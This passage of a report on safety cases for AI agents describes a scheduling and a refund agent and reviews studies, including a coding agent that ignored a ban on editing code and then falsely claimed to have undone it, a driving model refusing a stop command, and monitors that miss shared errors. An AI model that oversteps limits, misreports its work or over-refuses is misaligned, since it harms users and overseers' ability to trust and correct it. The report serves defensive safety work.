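| Invents a software package | 1 | 6 |
| Violates copyright | 1 | 10 |

Researchers had therefore missed some common failures and concentrated on others that developers rarely reported. In one incident, a developer told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change. In another, an agent chose an expensive database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

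Some of the failures described as "novel" may have been familiar to researchers in other fields, because Al Hasan and Biswas excluded general AI safety papers that were not about programming. Even so, the comparison suggests that a company may miss failures if it compiles its list by reading papers about its own kind of system.

The results show that agents can ignore a clear prohibition and misreport their work, and an employer has no good reason to assume that a scheduling agent never will. They do not show how often this would happen in a shop. The study counts complaints but not successful tasks, so it cannot give a failure rate even for coding. Coding agents can also delete files and run commands, while the refund agent can only pay, refuse or pass on a request. In a small sample of 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas traced nine to the model and six to the software around it. The retailer's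 agents would run on different software, so some of their failures would be different too.

Workplace failures may also be harder to discover than coding failures. A developer notices when a program stops working and knows where to report it. But an employee who gets a bad shift from the AI system may blame her manager, and a customer whose valid claim the system refuses may assume the refusal is correct.

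A company can estimate how often failures will fall outside its list, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures seen so far. Suppose testers sort 200 of the refund agent's mistakes by cause, and 12 causes appear only once. Then about 6% of future mistakes (12/200) will have a cause not on the list. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the mistakes, and they have to collect and sort new ones when the model changes.

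### A safety argument for a car that obeys speech

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument around two known failure modes. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model turns the text into a command for the car. The hazard was delayed steering. One branch of the argument covered delay from slow responses, and the other covered delay from "value misalignment", when the model's behaviour does not match human values or the driver's intentions.

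The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four language models. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel almost 3 km. The models were released in 2025 or earlier, and newer or smaller ones may respond faster.

On the other branch, when the researchers said "Stop here please," GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request. Refusals are meant to prevent harm, but this one could have caused a crash. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that excessive caution contributed to 15 of the coding incidents they studied.

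Both branches remained incomplete. The researchers could at least measure response time, and most of the models were too slow. For misalignment, the errors in the tests meant that a model would have to be adapted to driving before use, and it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. "Value misalignment" is also too broad to measure with one rate or prevent with one control. A refusal to stop and a turn in the wrong direction could both count as misalignment, but preventing one does little to prevent the other.

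The tests also revealed failures that the argument did not obviously cover. The researchers said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but in Claude Opus 4.5's run the transcription was empty, and the model still issued a command to move to the left lane. An argument about delayed steering would not cover this failure even if both branches were complete, because the steering was wrong rather than late.

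A second model can be a weak checker because it may make the same choice as the first. When the researchers said "Please speed up" on the motorway, all four models, from three companies, chose to move to the left lane. That might be a reasonable or a dangerous way to go faster, but any of these models would probably have approved another's choice. Their shared instructions may explain the agreement, since Talk2Drive's simple keyword rule also chose the left lane. If a company gives its agent and its checker the same instructions, the checker may approve the agent's mistakes.

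Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often these failures happen, and Feakins and colleagues set out only to show that they are possible. That is enough to call into question any claim in a safety argument that the list of failure modes was complete.

### Should the case rest on outcomes instead?

A company can list the outcomes it wants to prevent even if their causes are endless. The scheduler has the same five hazards whether an optimiser or a language model writes the rosters. Al Hasan and Biswas found 33 types of risk but only a few kinds of damage: 411 incidents degraded a system, 170 lost data, 101 breached security and 48 cost money, with some incidents doing more than one of these. Two of the risk types missing from earlier papers, destroying data and getting round access controls, are also outcomes that any cautious owner of a computer system could have listed.

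Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is another example. Its AI agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026). Nobody would have listed either mistake as a failure mode in advance. But the agent buying goods the café cannot use is an obvious hazard, and a spending limit for each product would contain it whatever the cause.

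This argument is right wherever a program can recognise the bad outcome. If the language-based scheduler proposed a short gap between shifts in 5% of rosters, for reasons nobody understood, the rest-period program would still block every one of those rosters. Because the controls catch every case of that hazard, unlisted causes do not raise the remaining failure rate. The chain can also compute cuts in hours, empty shifts and each group's share of daytime work. H-3 is the only hazard that programs mostly cannot detect, because no record shows whether an assistant's mother has returned to hospital or come home.

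Refunds are more difficult, because no program can recognise a wrongful refusal of a claim like the broken kettle. Staff can still measure the rate of wrongful refusals by checking random cases, whatever the causes. But that rate holds only while the model and the mix of requests stay the same, and the retailer needs to know the causes to predict the effect of a change. For example, if most wrongful refusals involve messages in a customer's second language, opening a branch in another country could double the rate. The rate could also rise in January, when customers return Christmas gifts, if most wrongful refusals involve faulty goods.

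A list of hazards also stays short only if the system can do few things. The optimiser has five hazards partly because it can only fill shifts or leave them empty. Luna could hire, buy, email and give interviews, and each of these brings hazards that a scheduler does not have. If the chain gave its scheduling agent an email account, the chain would have to redo its list of hazards as well as its list of causes.

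The safety case should therefore be organised by outcome, as the scheduler's outline already is. Lists like Vinay's are then a useful source of test cases. A tester who reads "loss of context" can tell the agent in March that someone cannot work late shifts, send it 40 unrelated messages, and check whether the September roster gives that person late shifts.

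## Limiting, checking and updating a language-based system

The language-based scheduler reads staff messages, writes the roster and replies to people. Much of the optimiser's safety case does not apply to it, because nobody can test it on every message or list every way it might go wrong. The chain can recover many of the claims by using the language model only to turn each message into entries on the availability form and leaving the rest to ordinary software.

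A language model is a poor choice for writing the roster. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English, including 149 about rostering nurses, without letting them use other software. On average, only 15.2% of the schedules satisfied every hard rule. GPT-5.5 did best, with 55.9%, and newer models may well do better. Some models also broke more or fewer rules when the same problem listed its rules in a different order, whereas an optimiser enforces its hard rules in whatever order they are listed.

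Other designers divide the work in a similar way. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a staffing agent whose language model calls a separate scheduler that enforces the constraints. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) uses a language model to extract information from a written description, then builds the mathematical model from expert-written rules and templates.

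### The scheduler with a smaller job for the model

The new version works in five steps:

1. A program identifies the sender from their login and passes the message to the language model.
2. The model fills in the form's 21 boxes, a start date and an end date, and ticks "something else" if the message contains anything the form doesn't cover. It can do nothing more.
3. The sender sees the entries in fixed wording, such as "You cannot work evenings from 9 to 15 March", and confirms or corrects them.
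4. The optimiser writes the roster from the confirmed entries. A runtime check, which is a separate program, then tests the roster against the rules on rest, contracts, usual hours and availability. It tests managers' later changes too.
5. A person handles the rest, including messages marked "something else", entries that nobody confirmed and weeks in which the optimiser finds no roster.

For the assistant who wrote about her sick note, Darren, a missed break and Saturdays off "from now on", the model should enter the Saturdays and tick "something else", so that her manager reads the whole message. If the form only accepts end dates within the next eight weeks, one sentence can't take her off Saturdays permanently. Even if the model treats her words as a command, it can only fill in her own form wrongly or fail to pass on the sick note. It can't promise her anything, because people wrote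 the replies in advance.

If a quarter of the 2,400 staff write each week, the chain gets 600 messages. If 15% of those messages need a person to read them, each shop manager has one or two a week, which is far more realistic than checking 200 shifts.

### Which claims hold again

The table takes the claims from the optimiser's outline, with the repairs that followed the search for defeaters.

| Claim | With the smaller job | What remains open |
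| --- | --- | --- |
| G1: no roster or recorded change has a planned gap of less than 11 hours | Holds again | Overruns and unrecorded swaps, as before |
| G2: nobody's hours fall more than 20% below their usual level unless they asked for fewer | Mostly holds | A misread message could count as asking for fewer |
| G3: staff can work their shifts and hear about changes in time | Holds only in part | The confirmed entries may be wrong |
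| G4: every shop has enough people | Holds as well as it did with the form | A misreading could rule out someone who is available |
| G5: each group gets a fair share of daytime work and full hours | The chain can measure this as before | The model may misread some groups more often |
| G6: the list of hazards is complete enough | Does not hold yet | Misreadings, lost messages and discouraging replies are new |

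G2's exception for employees who ask for fewer hours is easy to miss. With the original form, only the employee could make that request, but now a model's mistake could trigger the exception and remove the protection for someone's income. The chain should accept these requests only on a separate form that no language model fills in.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why some of these claims recover better than others. A check can be very reliable if conventional software supplies all its information. For example, a navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. But if the check relies on an AI system's interpretation of the world, it won't catch errors in that interpretation. The rest rule needs only shift times, so the model's reading errors don't affect it. The availability rule compares the roster with a form that the model filled in, so those errors can affect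 its result.

Suppose the model misreads 5% of the 600 messages, or 30 a week. The senders correct 18 of the forms and confirm the other 12 without reading them properly. The roster then passes every check, and 12 people may get shifts they can't work. Their main protection is then the right to a different shift if they report the clash within three days.

The check also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The hazard analysis included a swap that gives someone a tenth working day in a row, but no claim in the outline limits consecutive days. The check would therefore pass the swap as long as each gap between shifts lasted 11 hours.

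In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) found the same weakness when they tested a runtime check in a driving simulator. Their rule required the car's software to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence score above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the software failed 31 times without any sign of trouble. The check caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In the two it missed, the software had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

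Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. But a program can apply this rule only if it has another way to tell that the object is a pedestrian. A simulator can provide that information, but a car on a real road may have no way to get it. The chain would have the same problem with a rule that the form must match what the sender meant.

A refusal can also do harm without breaking any rule. Suppose the optimiser can't give an assistant the evenings off that she asked for. She gets the fixed reply "We could not meet your request this week", decides that asking is pointless and pays for a sitter she can't afford. The chain's figures then improve because she stops making requests that it might refuse. A reply that gives the reason and names someone to talk to might help, but the chain would have to ask staff whether it does.

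### The refund agent

In the new version of the refund agent, the model only lists the facts in a customer's message, a control taken from the agent's fairness analysis. A program looks up the policy by product and purchase date, so the Christmas rules can't apply to something bought in July. If the recorded facts are enough to decide the request, the program pays or refuses. Staff decide the rest. If those are the 500 requests a month that the agent was unsure about, this costs the $2,500 calculated earlier.

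The retailer keeps the limit of $200 per request and adds a daily limit of $40,000. Payments average about $24,000 a day (9,000 a month at $80 each), but a fault that made the agent pay the maximum on every request would cost the retailer about $67,000 in a day without the daily limit. Once payments reached the daily limit, further requests would wait for staff, because refusing them automatically would penalize customers for a fault in the retailer's system.

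Spending limits protect the retailer but don't help a customer with a valid claim, so every refusal needs a button that sends the case to a person. The model may still record "it stopped" as a change of mind instead of a fault, and the program, though working as designed, will then apply the wrong policy. Many customers refused this way won't appeal, so staff also have to check a random sample of refusals.

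### Adding up the risk from several layers

Each step of the new design can fail, so an estimate for the whole chain has to combine the failure rates of its steps. Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to do this for agents with three layers of checks. In their example, a carer tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 pm and not to disturb anyone who is resting.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
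- The operational layer checks the plan against the current situation. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer acts while the robot moves. It stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each of the three layers has an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability, and one layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. For example, the operational layer assumes that the plan it receives is authorised. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check can't replace all three layers, because the information each layer needs becomes available at a different time.

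For illustration, they set the probabilities at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that all three guarantees hold is then at least:

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The three layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. In the worst case, their failures never coincide, so at least one layer fails 23% of the time. This upper limit holds even if the failures are not independent, which is useful when several layers rely on the same language model.

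The result can be better if early layers remove plans that would cause trouble later. Suppose the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the plans that pass the user layer, and the functional layer on 96% of those that pass both. The probability that all three layers succeed is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. To use this figure, a company would have to measure how each layer performs on the plans that reach it.

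A safety case should not use 0.830, the paper's other supposed minimum, because it is a maximum. It comes from adding 0.02 to 0.77 for each of the three pairs of layers that can fail together, and this sum is too high whenever all three layers can fail at once. The paper gives a lower figure, 0.826, as exact. It also presents 0.857 as exact, and the figures 0.826 and 0.857 differ because they rest on inconsistent assumptions about joint failures.

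Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's probability falls to 0.75, the minimum drops to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings the minimum back only to 0.73. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a company must re-estimate the probabilities after a model update, and that standard statistics don't apply directly because each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier ones.

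The scheduler can fail because a form is wrong, the chain's records are out of date, or the runtime check has a fault. Suppose that each week wrong forms affect 0.5% of the 2,400 staff (the 12 misread messages), outdated records affect 0.1%, and faults in the check affect 0.01%. At most 0.61% of staff, or about 15 people, get a roster affected by at least one of these failures. Making the check perfect would spare at most one person every four weeks, so the chain should spend its money on better reading and confirmation.

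### Rules that agents cannot break

The daily refund limit is harder to enforce because several copies of the agent may work at once. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. If one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, each payment is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

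In Sterling's design, agents can't change anything themselves. Each agent gets only the information it needs and proposes an action to a central program. That program has access to all the information, works out what the situation would be after the action, and tests it against a list of written rules. It then accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it to a person, and records each decision in a log that nobody can edit.

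Sterling proves that the rules always hold, whatever the agents propose. The rules hold at the start, and only the central program can change anything. It accepts a change only if the rules still hold afterwards, so they hold after every change. A confused or manipulated agent can waste the program's time but can't break a rule.

One of Sterling's applications closely resembles the Sunday closing shift. A patient who has been drug-free for over 90 days is entitled to three detailed drug tests in 90 days. He has one on 23 March, and three days later a quick test detects opioids. His treatment provider then orders a second detailed test, which looks fine to a billing agent with the old information. But the relapse has cut his entitlement to one test a week, so the insurer won't pay. In both cases, the mistake arises because two parties each have half the facts, and a central program with all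 the facts can prevent it.

The proof has limits that a safety case should list as assumptions:

- The records must be true. The program can't detect a shift that ended late if nobody recorded it.
- The software must match the mathematics. Sterling expects real software to have bugs and recommends a further layer of monitoring.
- People must respect the rules too. In the version with human review, the reviewer can approve a change that breaks them.
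- The proof covers only harmful actions. A program that rejected every roster would never break a rule, but the shops would have no rosters.

A system can also be proved to follow the wrong rule. Under the first version of the scheduler's 20% limit, someone could lose almost half their income by the ninth week without any roster breaking the limit. Sterling's theorem would have guaranteed that the limit held, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for a guarantee of stable income. Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly specified rule like any other.

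The form of the rules can cause a similar mistake. In this design, each rule applies only to the situation after a change. A rule such as "Hours must not fall by more than 20%" therefore works only if the records include each person's usual hours. If the chain leaves these out, it can't write the rule it needs and may settle for a weaker one, such as a minimum of three shifts.

Sterling suggests finding missing rules by following one case from start to finish and asking at each step which changes an expert would forbid. For example, a reviewer could trace a shop assistant's schedule from her first roster through a holiday, an illness, a shift swap and a move to another shop. The reviewer would probably find at the swap that no rule limits how many days in a row she can work.

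### Withholding a decision

A system can also limit harm by declining to decide. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this for automated job interviews. A language model wrote answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers showed the required skill, some showed bad practice and some left out information needed to judge. Each came in three wordings, and the final test had 216 answers.

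The full system judges each answer on three criteria and must quote the words that support each judgement. A program checks that each quotation appears in the answer. The applicant advances if there is good evidence on all three criteria and is rejected if there is bad evidence on any of them. Otherwise the system withholds its decision. It also withholds all three decisions if wordings with the same meaning lead to different decisions.

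| Method | Withheld | Disagreed with the reference, among decisions made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only | 28.7% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Judging the evidence | 7.4% | 4.5% (9 of 200) |
| The same, with checked quotations | 9.7% | 4.1% (8 of 195) |
| The full system, with the wording test | 14.8% | 3.8% (7 of 184) |

The full system withheld about half as many decisions as plain scoring, but the decisions it did not withhold disagreed with the reference about twice as often, so neither is clearly better. The wording test withheld 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. It did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference. A random selection of 26 would have included only three or four that disagreed.

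These percentages measure agreement with other AI judgements, because AI produced most of the reference answers. The study involved no real applicants, and nobody checked whether the people who advanced could do the job. A real applicant gives only one answer, so an employer would need a model to reword it, and the rewording might change its meaning.

Alsayed warns that withholding a decision is not the same as human oversight. Someone must be responsible for the case, be able to get more evidence, and let the applicant challenge the result. A system that withholds 14.8% of decisions would leave people to assess 148 of 1,000 applicants. If the employer has time for only 50, the other 98 will probably hear nothing, which is a rejection in practice.

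The scheduler could create the same problem. If nobody has read a message marked "something else" by the time the optimiser runs, the roster will not reflect it. The chain needs a default that protects the sender, such as keeping her off any shift the message might concern until someone has read it. This may leave shifts empty, but that gives the manager a good reason to read the message.

### Which changes reopen the case

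A safety case describes a system at one point in time, so the chain should decide in advance which changes will require it to recheck a claim.

| Change | What to look at again | Evidence needed before use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier releases a new model version | Every claim that relies on reading messages | Old messages run through both versions |
| Someone edits the model's instructions | The same claims | The same comparison |
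| Head office changes a policy | The program's rules and the fixed replies | Test cases just inside and just outside the new limit |
| A 61st shop opens | Rest, staffing and fair shares | Data on its sales and on staff who work elsewhere, then a month of closer checks |
| Someone gives the model a new tool | The list of hazards | A new hazard analysis |

If the chain runs 5,000 past messages through the old and new versions and they produce different forms for 80, staff need to read only those 80 to find out whether the new version is better or worse. This comparison misses messages that both versions misread in the same way, so the chain still needs to check a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. It should also run a fixed set of messages every night, because a supplier may change the model without notice.

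### Live measures and when to switch off

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, live measures that show when a claim may no longer be true. If the main claim in a safety case is that a self-driving car never hits pedestrians, an indicator could be how often the car comes within a metre of one. If one car does this too often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. The chain can likewise compare one shop with the other 59.

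| Claim | Live measure | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planned gap is under 11 hours | A second program recounts the gaps in published rosters and changes | One short gap | Managers check rest by hand until someone repairs the runtime check |
| Forms match messages | Staff compare 300 random messages a month with the confirmed forms | 12 wrong forms | Staff fill in the form themselves |
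| A refusal doesn't stop people asking | The share who write again within eight weeks, after a refusal and after a success | A difference of ten percentage points | Someone outside the shop interviews staff, and the chain rewrites the reply |
| The retailer refuses valid refund requests only below the stated rate | Staff decide 300 random refusals a month again | Seven wrongful refusals | Staff take over all refusals |

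If 2% of forms contain an uncorrected mistake, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 will include about six. The second trigger, set at 12, will then give a false alarm in about one month in 50. But if the error rate doubles, the chain has only slightly better than an even chance of noticing in the first month. By contrast, a single short gap is enough to trigger a response, because the runtime check should block every one.

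Yang and Wang describe three responses to an alarm: stopping, switching to a simpler backup, or carrying on with fewer functions. The scheduler can switch to having staff fill in the form themselves, and the optimiser works just as well. The refund program can keep paying clear cases while staff handle the rest.

Switching off the system can cause harm. If someone stops the scheduler and no manager has written a roster by hand for two years, staff may get no roster. The chain should practise working without the language model, for example for one week each quarter. The safety case should also name a person who can switch the model off without needing permission from anyone whose budget benefits from it.

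### Automatic evidence and human approval

If the supplier updates its model every few weeks, repeating all this work by hand may be too slow. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes producing the evidence automatically with each release. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record containing the property tested, the measure, the value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. When a component changes, its fingerprint no longer matches, so the software finds every claim that relied on the old result and reruns the checks for those claims. It then allows or blocks the release according to written limits.

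The fingerprints solve a real problem, because nobody can accidentally use last year's test results to support this year's model. The rest of the method depends on how well people choose the calculations and limits. Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers from 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95. The company adds 2,000 documents that score 0.80, and the software calculates a new score of 0.92:

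(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This average weights every document equally. If half of the customers' questions concern the new documents, the relevant score is only 0.875. The refund agent would have the same problem if the retailer added a short, badly written policy on faulty goods just before January.

In Zhao's example, software also monitors the chatbot after release. It alerts engineers if the chatbot's rate of factual errors reaches 3%, and restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. When the rate rises from 2% to 5%, the software restores the previous version. But the rate probably rose because customers started asking about subjects the documents don't cover well. The previous version may handle those questions no better, and an engineer who looked into the cause would probably add documents instead.

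This example supports a wider objection to automatic approval. A safety case should record why somebody judged a risk acceptable, including who accepted ten wrongful refusals a month and what they knew at the time. Software can confirm that the number is still below ten, but it can't detect that the wrongly refused customers are now all elderly unless someone has thought to measure that, and it can't decide whether this makes the number unacceptable. In Zhao's comparison with traditional practice, an automatic decision replaces human approval. Zhao later accepts that some judgements are hard to measure, and suggests that certain releases should also need an expert's signed review.

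It makes sense to let software block any release or switch to the backup without human approval, but to limit what it can approve. It could approve a new model version if all the results stay within their limits and nothing in the argument has changed. A new tool, a new group of users, a looser limit or a change to an assumption would need a named person to read the affected part of the case and write down why the risk is still acceptable. If that happens five or six times a year, the reviewer will have time to consider each change and disagree. Requiring a signature on every release would not solve the problem, because someone who signs 50 a year will soon approve them without reading, as managers do with draft rosters.
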